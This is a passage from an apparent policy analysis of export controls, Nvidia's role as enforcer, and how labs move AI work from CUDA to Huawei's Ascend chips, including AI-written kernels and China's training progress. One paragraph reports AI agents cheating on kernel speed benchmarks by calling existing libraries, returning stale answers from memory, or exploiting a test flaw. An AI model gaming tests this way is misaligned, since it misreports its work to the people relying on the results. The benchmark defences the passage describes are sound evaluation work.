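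The legal basis was uncertain. Egan (2026), in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, describes the controls as unprecedented. A user of a hosted model sends text to a server and receives text back, but never receives the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Lawyers therefore disagree about whether this access is an export. BIS introduced a specific control on some unpublished weights in January 2025, but never enforced it and removed it in the November 2026 rule.

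Even so, the order worked within hours because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled. Nobody had to change a driver or locate a chip. If Anthropic had published the weights, people could have kept using their own copies, just as CUDA users could keep using their copies of CUDA after a cut-off.

The Trump administration had also established a framework, which it described as voluntary, for giving the government access to new models before release. Conner (2026) argues in *The Many Open Questions* that it is a licensing system in practice. The framework is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell which models it covers. This makes it a poor example of the narrow, predictable commitment that Clayton and colleagues' model supports.

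The EU also regulates developers directly through its AI Act, which requires them to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model passes the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, regardless of the chips they used. The Commission therefore receives self-reported information without any control over CUDA.

### Chip makers as enforcers

A chip maker's power over customers comes mainly from contracts. Nvidia can usually choose whom to supply, and can make delivery, technical support, warranty service or partner status depend on accepting its conditions. This gives a neocloud that needs new chips every year a strong incentive to accept, but matters much less to someone who bought chips second-hand and never signed an agreement with Nvidia.

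Nvidia's signing keys give it greater technical control, but if it used them to disable a paying customer's chips, the customer could sue unless the contract or the law allowed Nvidia to do so. Competition law can also limit the conditions Nvidia sets. When China approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020, it required Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. In September 2025, China's market regulator said a preliminary investigation had found that Nvidia broke the country's competition law.

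The other difficulty is that Nvidia earns money from the customers it is supposed to police. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, bought large numbers of Nvidia chips and is now under US investigation over suspected smuggling to China. When press reports questioned Megaspeed's activities in 2025, Nvidia said it had found no reason to believe the company was diverting chips. New reports raised further questions in 2026. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the remote access rule as the first policy response to the affair.

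In his statement to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, Huang said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips. He also said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was doing so. Even if both statements are true, a seller has little financial reason to look for evidence that would cost it a sale. Lawmakers also questioned Nvidia's general counsel, whose testimony they said differed from Huang's, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

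A simple calculation shows the conflict of interest. Suppose a customer that might be a smuggler orders $100 million worth of chips. At a margin of 70 percent, the low end of Bruegel's range, Nvidia would make $70 million. In a case against Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, BIS described a fine of twice the transaction's value as the legal maximum. If p is the chance that Nvidia has to pay such a fine, the expected fine exceeds the profit when

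p × 200 > 70,

or when p is above 35 percent. Bosch disclosed its own violations and paid BIS half the value of its shipments. At that rate the fine would be $50 million, which is less than the profit even if Nvidia were certain to pay it.

The calculation leaves out some strong deterrents. Executives can face criminal charges, and BIS can take away a company's right to export. Investors may also punish the company. By the time of the hearing, Nvidia had lost more than $2 trillion in market value since its October peak, though other events may have contributed. During a shortage, Nvidia can also sell the same chips to someone else, so refusing a suspicious customer costs it little. Nvidia would have more reason to accept such customers if supply caught up with demand.

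At the hearing, committee chairman Tim Scott asked whether companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of putting profits ahead of national security and asked why the government had allowed it. Nvidia has created a chief compliance officer post and a board committee on export controls, but both are part of the company. An outside auditor with access to Nvidia's sales records and attestation results would be more independent. Petrie's proposal to let regulators issue chip licences would also separate enforcement from sales, though Nvidia would still sign the firmware.

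### PyTorch's maintainers

The PyTorch Foundation keeps business decisions separate from technical ones. Companies pay for membership, and top-level members have seats on a governing board that handles matters such as the budget and the PyTorch trademark. Huawei joined at that level in 2023. It can contribute despite being on the Entity List because the work is public and the resulting code is exempt from export rules.

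Maintainers make PyTorch's technical decisions. Module maintainers look after individual parts of the project, core maintainers oversee all of it, and a lead core maintainer can settle disagreements. They hold these positions as individuals, so a company cannot buy one by joining the foundation, although many maintainers work for member companies.

PyTorch's maintainers could add a reporting hook to the official version and turn it on by default. Many users would probably leave it on, particularly if it helped them find faults or prepare reports for a regulator. The PyTorch Foundation could also bar versions without the hook from using the PyTorch name.

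PyTorch's licence lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the code as long as they keep the copyright notice and a few standard terms. Huawei or a group of labs could therefore remove an oversight hook and continue development under another name. They would then have to transfer improvements from the official version or write their own. That could take a large team years, but removing only the hook and regularly updating the rest would take much less work.

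A dispute over reporting could also damage cooperation within the foundation. Huawei and Nvidia both benefit from a common framework, and members would have reason to resist a feature that seemed to help one government monitor another country's companies.

### What AI labs can require

AI labs can set conditions as customers. A lab that rents tens of thousands of chips could require its cloud provider to prove where the chips are, attest to their firmware, keep records of driver changes, and admit an independent auditor. The lab would rely on its contract and on how much the provider wanted its business. Anthropic, as a major customer of Amazon and Google, is in a better position to negotiate such terms than a start-up renting fifty GPUs.

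These terms could make a lab's own safety reports more credible, because some of the evidence would come from the cloud provider. The terms would not give the lab access to information about other tenants, whose contracts also protect their secrets. A rival could rent from another provider or buy its own chips. If several labs agreed to boycott any provider that served a non-compliant competitor, they could face an antitrust case.

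Labs also write programming tools that others depend on. OpenAI created Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels, and published it as open source. PyTorch's compiler uses it. OpenAI could decline to develop a feature or withdraw its engineers, but it could not take back the published code, so it has much the same power over Triton as PyTorch's maintainers have over PyTorch.

Hosted models give labs more control, because a lab can monitor how customers use them, refuse certain requests and close accounts. Since September 2025, Anthropic has barred companies that are more than half owned by entities in countries it does not serve, including China. The ban also denies those companies an AI assistant that could help them rewrite CUDA code for other chips, but they can use other labs' models, including ones with downloadable weights. Once a lab has published its weights, it can still set licence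 terms but has no technical means of enforcing them.

Google controls more of its stack than the other labs do because it designs the TPU, runs a cloud service, maintains the JAX framework and trains its own models. It could add reporting at almost every level for its own work and require some reporting from customers who rent TPUs. But those customers include Anthropic, which competes with Google. Detailed readings from Anthropic's training runs could help both a regulator and Google's own lab, so Anthropic would have good reason to insist that only an independent auditor receive them.

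## How do developers move AI work off CUDA?

A lab that objects to conditions on CUDA has five main ways to move its software to other chips: a PyTorch plugin, translation of CUDA programs, chips that resemble Nvidia's, portable kernel languages, and kernels written by AI. Many labs combine several.

### Plugging a new backend into PyTorch

A lab that writes ordinary PyTorch can start with Huawei's torch_npu plugin, which attaches its own functions to PrivateUse1, the device type that PyTorch reserves for outside hardware. The move takes four steps:

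1. The developer installs matching versions of PyTorch, torch_npu and CANN.
2. In the model's code, the developer changes the device name from "cuda" to "npu", and replaces Nvidia's communication library NCCL with Huawei's HCCL.
3. When the model multiplies two matrices, PyTorch's dispatcher sends the call to torch_npu.
4. torch_npu calls a ready-made CANN kernel, which runs on the Ascend chip.

The lab keeps its model code and most of its training script but loses any kernels it wrote in CUDA and any third-party extensions that contain CUDA code. McMahon quotes a software engineer who said that plugins unavoidably bring version mismatches, weak support for extensions and gaps in testing. A lab that only wants to run a finished model can instead export it to ONNX, an open file format for models, though some PyTorch operations don't convert cleanly.

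The plugin's speed is uneven. *From Experience to Expertise* (2026) describes an AI system that wrote replacements for torch_npu's kernels. For the 16 operations where the replacements gave correct answers, they ran at 0.38 to 71 times the speed of the originals, with a median of 1.54. These 16 are not a random sample, but the range suggests that Huawei has tuned some operations well and others very little.

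### Translating CUDA programs

A lab can try to translate the kernels that the plugin does not handle. This CUDA kernel multiplies two N×N matrices of 16-bit numbers, A and B, and assumes that N is a multiple of 32.

```
__global__ void matmul(half* A, half* B, float* C, int N) {
    __shared__ half As[32][32], Bs[32][32];
    int tx = threadIdx.x, ty = threadIdx.y;
    int row = blockIdx.y * 32 + ty;
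    int col = blockIdx.x * 32 + tx;
    float sum = 0;
    for (int k = 0; k < N; k += 32) {
        As[ty][tx] = A[row * N + k + tx];
        Bs[ty][tx] = B[(k + ty) * N + col];
        __syncthreads();
        for (int i = 0; i < 32; i++)
            sum += float(As[ty][i]) * float(Bs[i][tx]);
        __syncthreads();
    }
    C[row * N + col] = sum;
}
```

Each thread computes one number in the result, and a block of 1,024 threads computes a tile of 32 by 32 numbers. The threads first copy a tile of A and a tile of B into shared memory, a small, fast memory on the chip. They wait until all have finished copying (`__syncthreads`), multiply the two tiles, and move on to the next pair. Each copied number is used in 32 multiplications, which avoids many slow reads from the chip's main memory.

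AMD's programming language HIP imitates CUDA so closely that its compiler accepts this kernel almost unchanged. In the rest of the program, a tool called hipify renames Nvidia's functions, for example from `cudaMalloc` to `hipMalloc`, and replaces calls to Nvidia's libraries with calls to AMD's. The developer fixes what the tool could not convert, compiles the program and tunes it. PyTorch's AMD version is made from its CUDA code this way. In 2016 AMD said that 99.6 percent of Caffe, an early AI framework with about 55,000 lines of code, needed either no changes or only automatic ones.

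The code that Hipify cannot convert can be the most valuable. It includes passages in PTX, which experts use to control Nvidia's tensor cores directly. Some kernels also assume that threads run in groups of 32, called warps, while AMD's data-centre chips use groups of 64. Even a correct translation keeps tile sizes chosen for an Nvidia chip. Moore Threads offers a similar converter for its own chips.

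ZLUDA works without a program's source code. It replaces Nvidia's libcuda and, while the compiled program runs, translates its PTX into code for an AMD chip. The CUDA licence clause seems aimed at this kind of translation. In tests by Phoronix in 2024, the 3D program Blender ran faster on AMD cards through ZLUDA than in its own AMD version. Training a large model is harder because ZLUDA must also supply substitutes for libraries such as cuBLAS and NCCL.

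### Chips that resemble Nvidia's

Translation works for AMD partly because its chips, like Nvidia's, run thousands of threads in blocks. When one group of threads on a GPU waits for data, the hardware runs another group. Older Ascend chips instead have separate units for moving data, multiplying matrices and doing other arithmetic, and *Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs* (2026) explains that the programmer has to coordinate them explicitly. The matrix kernel above would need a new design to run on these chips.

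Huawei has narrowed this difference with the Ascend 950PR chip and a new version of its software, CANN Next. According to Zuhair in *Huawei’s Ascend 950PR AI Chip Just Won Over Chinese Customers*, CANN Next has thread blocks, warps and kernel launches like CUDA's. Developers must still write new code, because CANN Next does not translate CUDA programs, but they can write it in a style similar to CUDA's. They then compile it for Ascend with thread counts and block sizes suited to Huawei's hardware.

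The resemblance covers only part of the chip. According to *CANNBot-CAKE*, a Huawei technical report (Pan, Gao et al., 2026), the new mode runs up to 2,048 threads on each vector core, in warps of 32 like Nvidia's. It suits irregular work such as looking up scattered entries in a table. But separate units multiply matrices, and they keep the same basic operations as on earlier Ascend chips. Developers could therefore carry over their CUDA techniques for table-lookup kernels more easily than those for fast matrix kernels.

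No public test appears to have measured how much CUDA code developers can reuse this way. Reuters, as quoted by Zuhair, reported that Chinese technology companies were happier with the 950PR because it was more compatible with CUDA. That is evidence of demand, but little evidence of how long a port takes.

### Portable kernel languages

Developers can also write a kernel in a language that doesn't belong to one chip maker. Triton, OpenAI's kernel language, lets them describe operations on whole blocks of numbers, which a compiler then divides among threads. TileLang, which researchers at Peking University and Microsoft introduced in 2025, works in a similar way but gives experts more control. The matrix kernel becomes:

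```
with T.Kernel(N // 32, N // 32, threads=128) as (bx, by):
    As = T.alloc_shared((32, 32), "float16")
    Bs = T.alloc_shared((32, 32), "float16")
    Cs = T.alloc_fragment((32, 32), "float32")
    T.clear(Cs)
    for k in T.Pipelined(N // 32, num_stages=2):
        T.copy(A[by * 32, k * 32], As)
        T.copy(B[k * 32, bx * 32], Bs)
        T.gemm(As, Bs, Cs)
    T.copy(Cs, C[by * 32, bx * 32])
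```

The programmer still chooses the tile sizes and which memory holds the tiles, but no longer specifies which thread copies which number, when threads wait for one another, or how they share the multiplication. `T.gemm` selects the chip's matrix instructions, which the CUDA version above doesn't use. `T.Pipelined` fetches the next tiles while the chip multiplies the current ones. Writing that overlap in CUDA would take many more lines.

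*TileLang* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compares the speed of matrix multiplication written in TileLang with that of the chip makers' own libraries. TileLang was equally fast on Nvidia's H100, 3 percent slower on the A100 and 4 percent faster on AMD's MI300X. In the same tests, Triton reached roughly 88 percent of the libraries' speed on the H100 and 83 percent on the MI300X. A more complex attention kernel, written in about 70 lines of TileLang, reached up to 98 percent of the speed of a hand-optimised version on the H100.

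These results depend on work that developers must repeat for each type of chip. By default, `T.gemm` calls Nvidia's own code templates on Nvidia chips and hand-written code on AMD's. Wang and colleagues did not test Ascend and listed such chips as future work. Developers have since built an Ascend version of TileLang, and in autumn 2026 DeepSeek and Huawei released tools for it that build on CANN (Uko, 2026, *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*). A kernel written in TileLang can move to Ascend with few changes, but its speed there depends on how good the Ascend version is.

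DeepSeek already uses TileLang for its most advanced models. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes a set of TileLang kernels that each combine several operations and performed competitively. Nvidia also benefits from portable languages. According to 凤凰网's *老黄最担心的事还是发生了？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the DeepSeek release, Nvidia began providing its own backend for Triton that year.

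### Kernels written by AI

Language models were at first much worse at writing kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips than for CUDA. *MultiKernelBench* (2025) tested seven models on 285 kernel-writing tasks across GPUs, Google's TPUs and Ascend chips, and found large differences between platforms. Pan and colleagues cite published tests in which models produced a working kernel on the first attempt 44 to 53 percent of the time for CUDA, but at most 2.1 percent of the time for AscendC, Huawei's kernel language. One likely reason is that the public code models learn from contains little AscendC. The language is also hard to write, because each kernel needs a second program that sets how the data is divided and moved around the chip.

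Researchers have since stopped expecting models to write a finished kernel in one attempt. In *AscendCraft* (2026), models first wrote each kernel in a simpler language and then converted it to AscendC in stages. In *AgenticCANN*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models expert notes about the chip, which raised the share of simple operations with a working kernel from 57 to 86 percent. Other teams trained models on Ascend code or let them learn from earlier mistakes. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such method raised the rate of correct kernels from 11 to 83 percent.

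Huawei's own system, CAKE, combines several of these methods. It coordinates existing language models as follows:

1. A model turns the request into an exact description of the inputs, outputs and formula.
2. It writes a slow but reliable version in PyTorch to supply the right answers.
3. The system chooses one of four ways to generate code, based on how each performed on similar kernels.
4. A model writes the kernel and the program that divides the data.
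5. The system installs the kernel, runs it on a real chip and compares the answers.
6. If the kernel fails, a model repairs it. If the kernel works but is slow, models try faster variants.

Pan and colleagues tested CAKE on the 53 operations in Huawei's CANN Bench, which range from simple functions to attention. Its kernels passed every public test case and 98.3 percent of 4,240 hidden ones. On average, they were 1.33 times as fast as the baseline implementations.

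A developer who already has a working kernel may only want a faster one. *AscendGYM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 17 kernels from Huawei's libraries and an open-source project for running models on Ascend, which makes it closer to a comparison with expert code. About 70 percent of the pairings of model and agent software averaged speedups below 1.2x. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 produced correct kernels for every task with two different agent programs, but its speedup was 1.69x with one and only 1.05x with the other.

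| Test | Task | Correct kernels | Speed against existing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests cited by Pan and colleagues | Write AscendC in one attempt | At most 2.1% | – |
| *AscendCraft* | Write through a simpler language | – | 46% matched or beat PyTorch |
| Qiu and colleagues | Write six operations with expert notes | 90–100% for simple types, 56% for combined operations | Up to 6.65 times |
| Pan and colleagues | Write 53 operations, with repairs | 98.3% of hidden test cases | 1.33 times on average |
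| Zhang and colleagues | Speed up 17 working kernels | All tasks for the best models | Below 1.2 times for most combinations |

The rows come from different chips and baselines, so they do not form a single trend. Models that can test their code on a real chip and repair it can now produce correct Ascend kernels for most of the operations tested. They could not do this in a single attempt.

CAKE's result probably overstates its performance. Huawei built both the system and the benchmark, and the score uses the best result for each operation across several versions of the benchmark. The kernels also fall well short of the chip's theoretical speed limit, though it may be impossible for any real kernel to reach it. CANN Bench gives a correct kernel 75 points for matching the baseline and 100 for reaching the limit. CAKE averaged 79 on the public cases, and by Gao and colleagues' formula, a kernel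 with that score has closed only about 30 percent of the gap between the baseline and the limit.

Zhang and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, and stronger models have since appeared, so their results could understate what AI can do now. The results could also overstate it, because the 17 tasks were the easiest third of the benchmark. Claude Opus 5 with Anthropic's own agent software made every kernel at least 10 percent faster, using a median of 6.6 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) per kernel. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, that would cost $33 per kernel, far less than an engineer's time.

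AI agents also sometimes cheat on speed tests. Gao and colleagues describe an Nvidia benchmark where some submissions called Nvidia's existing library instead of running the new kernel, and others returned correct answers left in memory without computing anything. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced speedups of 10 to 100 times for CUDA kernels, then acknowledged that its system had exploited a flaw in the test. CANN Bench therefore hides most of its test cases, checks that the submitted kernel did the work, and protects the timer.

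There is less evidence from other chips. Gao and colleagues cite a test of leading models on 102 kernels for AMD's neural processors, which are small AI chips distinct from its GPUs. The models' code averaged only about 10 percent when scored on its use of the chip's parallel instructions.

### Is CUDA's advantage disappearing?

In July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that Chinese chips had a historic opportunity to replace foreign ones, and according to the headline of TechNews' *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (2026), he said Huawei could make Nvidia dispensable within a year. Feng (2026) also covered a transcript of his remarks in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*. Liang reportedly argued that AI coding and TileLang were quickly dismantling CUDA's advantage.

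DeepSeek has direct experience of both tools, so Liang's view of kernel writing deserves weight. But he was speaking to investors, and his company gains if Chinese chips look safe to build on. He also blamed limited computing power for most of China's 6-to-18-month lag behind the United States (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*). Better kernels can ease that shortage by making each chip more useful, but they don't increase the supply of chips.

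A faster kernel also speeds up only its own share of the work. One task in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark uses a kernel from a small Qwen model. The kernel runs 56 times each time the model processes its input and takes 8.8 percent of the computing time, so doubling its speed would cut the total time by 4.4 percent. A lab needs good versions of many kernels before training becomes much cheaper.

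**Communication.** Many recent models spread specialised parts, called experts, over different chips and send each piece of text to only a few experts, which makes communication between chips harder. 凤凰网 warns that a poor communication library would leave 128 chips isolated and slowed by congestion. DeepSeek and Huawei therefore released a communication library alongside their kernels and worked on a system that links 128 Ascend 950 chips. CANN Bench and AscendGYM time individual kernels, so they don't show whether AI can tune communication between thousands of chips.

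**Numerical agreement.** Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the result. In 16-bit arithmetic, adding 2,048 + 1 + 1 from left to right gives 2,048, because the format cannot represent 2,049 and rounds it down to 2,048 each time. Adding the two ones first gives 2,050. Real kernels usually add in 32 bits, which makes the errors much smaller, but a new tile size or chip still changes the order. CANN Bench accepts a 16-bit kernel if its average error is below about 0.1 percent and its largest error is below about 1 percent, with exceptions for numbers near zero. A kernel can pass this test and still contribute to a problem over millions of training steps. DeepSeek sets a stricter goal, that its TileLang kernels match hand-written CUDA versions bit for bit.

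**Debugging.** AI-written kernels often compile but give wrong answers. *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026) traces such failures to rounding, the alignment of data in memory, the edges of tiles and poorly documented rules. A kernel that works on one Ascend chip can also fail on another. CAKE cut the running time of one complex kernel by 47 percent, using 20 rounds and 1,037 calls to language models. The kernel then failed 12 of 20 cases in official grading, which used a chip with 40 vector cores instead of 48. CAKE repaired it, though repair is easier when the faulty kernel is already known.

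**Long runs.** A benchmark takes seconds or minutes, while a frontier model trains for weeks or months. Rare faults, such as a chip that occasionally stalls, may appear only in runs that long. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of DeepSeek's V4 models on a large Ascend system. The team updated all the models' weights and used an AI agent to optimise kernels. This is a far broader test than running single kernels, but further training is usually much shorter than training from scratch. Meituan's 50,000-chip run is stronger evidence that Chinese chips can handle long training, though it doesn't show how much engineering it took.

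### Which switching costs are falling?

Ordinary PyTorch code was already easy to move off CUDA, and rewriting kernels is quickly getting easier. TileLang reduces the amount of chip-specific code, and AI can write or repair much of what remains. A lab also needs fewer engineers with years of Ascend experience, although someone still has to judge whether a kernel is safe to use.

Communication between chips, numerical checks and the recovery of failed runs are improving more slowly than kernels, because engineers learn how to improve them mainly by training large models on the new chips. AI agents may help here too, but each experiment needs a large cluster, while a kernel can be tested on one chip.

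These slower-moving costs matter more to a frontier lab. Take the low end of the earlier estimate, under which a project that costs 100 on Nvidia chips costs 150 on Ascend. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that rewriting code accounts for 5 of the extra 50, slower kernels for 25, and communication delays and failed runs for 20. If AI removed four fifths of the first cost and half of the second, the extra would be

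1 + 12.5 + 20 = 33.5.

The lab would still pay a third more than it would on Nvidia chips. For a company that only runs finished models, communication is simpler and failures do less damage, so the same tools could remove most of the extra cost.

Preparing for a cut-off has also become easier. A lab can have AI write Ascend versions of its kernels, test them on a few Ascend chips, and keep training on Nvidia chips, though it would not be ready to switch overnight.

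## How far has China's own software stack come?

By December 2026, Chinese companies were running several of their leading models on Chinese chips and had trained a few new models from scratch on those chips. DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance had not yet announced a flagship model trained that way. Much of this work runs on Huawei's CANN platform, though other Chinese chip designers have their own software.

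### From CANN's launch to the DeepSeek release

In October 2018, Huawei announced its first Ascend chips and CANN, which supplied ready-made kernels and tools for writing new ones. The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, and in 2020 the company lost access to TSMC's factories. Huawei kept developing CANN, largely for its own projects. In 2021 it reported training PanGu-α, a language model with 200 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 2,048 Ascend chips.

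Outsiders found CANN harder to work with. Tom's Hardware's *Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply* explains that developers received compiled packages that let PyTorch and other frameworks run on Ascend, while the compilers and libraries underneath stayed closed. If a CANN kernel returned a wrong result, a customer could not read the kernel's code to find out why. Few companies outside Huawei had many Ascend chips, so few developers were looking for such faults.

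In August 2025 Huawei said it would open CANN's source code. The next month it said it would publish most of the platform by the end of the year, but only the compiler's interfaces, which let other kernel languages connect to it. CANN is therefore more open than CUDA, although Huawei still controls a central part of it.

On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek and Huawei released Ascend versions of six open-source software tools, five of them DeepSeek's own. Shan and Patel list them as TileLang, a kernel language; DeepGEMM, for matrix multiplication; DeepEP, for communication between chips that hold different experts; FlashMLA, for attention; and two more libraries, TileKernels and DeepSelect. In their view, Huawei needed a frontier lab to prove that its chips worked, and DeepSeek needed more computing power than it could buy.

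DeepSeek is also reportedly influencing the design of Huawei's future chips (Hess, 2026, *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia*). Nvidia has long benefited from customers who tell it what their models need, and Huawei had no comparable partner. Shan and Patel already call Huawei's software ecosystem mature. Their article tests kernels, communication and a finished model, so its evidence supports that judgment better for running models than for training them.

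### Running finished models

Training a model places heavier demands on a stack than running it. DeepSeek's largest V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 1.6 TB, so 13 Ascend 910C chips with 128 GB of memory each can hold them when the model is running. Training also has to store corrections and running averages, which commonly brings the total to about 16 bytes per parameter. That is 25.6 TB, or 200 chips before counting working memory. All the chips in a training run must also stay synchronized for weeks, whereas a faulty chip in a running service affects only some users' requests.

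DeepSeek now uses Ascend 950 chips to serve its V4.1-Flash model to large numbers of users. On 1 December it published DeepInfer, the software behind that service, according to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), a report in the state-run *Global Times*. According to DeepSeek figures in *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), from the same newspaper, the typical user waited 277 milliseconds for the first word with prompts averaging 98,000 tokens, and each card earned about $17.60 an hour at off-peak prices. At that rate, a card running all year would bring in about $154,000 before the cost of hardware, electricity and staff.

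Other labs have followed. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, used only Chinese chips to answer requests during the trial of its GLM-5.3-Flash model in August, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026). MiniMax's M4, released in early December, runs on Huawei's Ascend 950DT and on the Zhenwu M890 from T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit. Yicai's *字节跳动回应国产芯片采用进度* (2026) reports that MiniMax coped with a shortage of fast memory by cutting the data the model stores for each token to a quarter of the previous amount and moving most of it to solid-state drives. MiniMax's founder still gave M4 only 50 points out of 100, and blamed limited computing power.

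It is often unclear whether claims about Chinese chips refer to training a model or running it. For example, James (2026), in *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*, described GLM-5.2 as "powered by Huawei silicon", which could mean either.

Announcements about data centres need similar care. In July 2026 Z.ai completed a "1GW-class" site that uses only Chinese AI chips, according to TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026) and Chang's *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre* (2026). The following month, TechNode's *Zhipu’s API User Base Nears 7 Million* (2026) reported that the company was adding more than 50,000 Chinese chips. At the 1.25 kilowatts per H100 implied by Sastry and colleagues' calculation, 50,000 chips would draw about 63 megawatts. Even at twice that power per chip, they would draw only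 125 megawatts, an eighth of a gigawatt. Unless Z.ai has many other chips there, the 1GW figure probably refers to the power the site could eventually supply.

### Adapting models

Labs adapt a model by training it further, for example to follow instructions. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government said that a 1,000-chip Ascend 910C cluster had further trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model, updating every parameter (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). *SLAI T-Rex* appears to describe the same work.

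The cluster had five times the memory needed to hold the data structures used to train the model, so the result is technically plausible. It is also an advance over running the model, because the chips had to compute and exchange gradients. But the team began with a model that already worked and could return to it if something went wrong. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported the result but noted that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded at running models and were still struggling with training, which is far more complex.

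### Training from scratch

The best-known failure came in 2025. In August, the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its planned R2 model on Ascend chips. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek ran into unstable performance, slow links between chips and limitations in CANN, so it went back to Nvidia for training and kept Ascend for running models. DeepSeek did not confirm the account.

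Tom's Hardware raises the possibility that DeepSeek had started working with CANN only that spring and ran out of time. Huawei, however, reported training Pangu Ultra, a 135-billion-parameter model, on 8,192 Ascend chips the same year. Huawei could evidently train a large model on the chips it had designed, but DeepSeek, one of China's best labs, could not quickly do the same.

In June 2026 the *South China Morning Post* published a list of five models that had used Chinese chips in training. Shen (2026) wrote in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* that none of China's top models was known to have gone through pre-training, the long first stage of training from scratch, on domestic chips. The article's keywords name GLM-Image, BitCPM-CANN, EvoPhys-World, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and a preview of Meituan's LongCat-2.0.

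Several reports since then qualify that statement. Meituan finished training LongCat-2.0 on its 50,000-card cluster in June, which contradicts Shen only if LongCat counts as a top model. In December, ByteDance said it had pre-trained its Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips. It released them in August 2025, so it must have trained them at least ten months before Shen's list, without this becoming widely known. Seed-OSS is an open model with 36 billion parameters, not ByteDance's flagship. The company presents it as practice for larger runs on the next generation of Chinese chips.

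China Telecom released Xing4.1-Preview in early December. Chi and Xu cite media reports that it trained the 285-billion-parameter model on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips, using Huawei's MindSpore framework throughout. The chips are strong at matrix multiplication and weaker at other arithmetic, so engineers adjusted the model's design to suit them. These adjustments and changes to the training system increased training speed by 15 to 30 percent. DeepSeek researchers estimated that a 910C performs about 60 percent as well as an H100, which would make the cluster equivalent to roughly 4,900 H100s, far fewer than the 100,000 Nvidia GPUs in xAI's 2024 cluster.

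| Stage | Model | Chinese chips | Reported problem or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Ascend 950DT | Slower chips than Nvidia's best |
| Running | MiniMax M4 | Ascend 950DT and Zhenwu M890 | Scarce computing power and fast memory |
| Running | GLM-5.3-Flash | Chinese chips of unstated make | – |
| Adapting | DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model | 1,000 Ascend 910C | Started from a finished model |
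| Training | DeepSeek R2 (2025) | Ascend, number unknown | Abandoned: instability, slow links, CANN |
| Training | Pangu Ultra | 8,192 Ascend | Huawei's own model |
| Training | Seed-OSS | Number unknown | Not ByteDance's flagship |
| Training | LongCat-2.0 | 50,000 cards | – |
| Training | Xing4.1-Preview | 8,192 Ascend 910C | Weak at non-matrix arithmetic |

DeepSeek may soon provide a better test. In November 2026, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relayed a Chinese newspaper report that cited industry sources. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) reports that the training would use Ascend 950 chips and could take place in 2027. Success would be especially significant because DeepSeek reportedly failed in 2025. The evidence about Alibaba is weaker. *国产大模型配国产芯片，会不会成未来AI发展主流？* (硬件小课堂, 2026), a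 self-published Chinese commentary, states that the next Qwen model has started training on T-Head chips, but Alibaba does not appear to have confirmed this.

### Budgets for 2027

Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese suppliers, according to a Reuters report carried in AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Tencent is considering moving as much as half. None of the three has settled on an amount, because they are waiting to see how strictly the United States enforces its new remote access rule, according to Faisal's account of the same story, *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance Shift 2027 Nvidia Budgets to Homegrown Chips* (2026).

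Until now, these companies could rent Nvidia chips abroad for work that Chinese chips did badly. If they lose that option, they will have to solve more of the remaining problems with training on Chinese chips. Their engineers would find and fix faults that also affect smaller users.

The state-owned telecom companies are also buying. Yicai reports that China Mobile opened a tender in November for 52,160 cards, about two and a half times its previous order. But if several big customers turn to suppliers that already cannot meet demand, their orders may mostly raise prices or divert chips from smaller labs rather than increase production.

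### Half of China's market, a few percent of Nvidia's output

Two widely quoted figures seem to contradict each other. Chinese suppliers have more than half of the country's AI chip market, yet forecasts put Huawei's output at a few percent of Nvidia's. The figures measure different things:

| Figure | What it counts | Compared with | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | AI chips from all Chinese makers | All AI chips sold in China | July 2026 |
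| About 4% | Computing power of Huawei's new chips, on generous assumptions | Computing power of Nvidia's new chips worldwide | Forecast for 2026, made in December 2025 |
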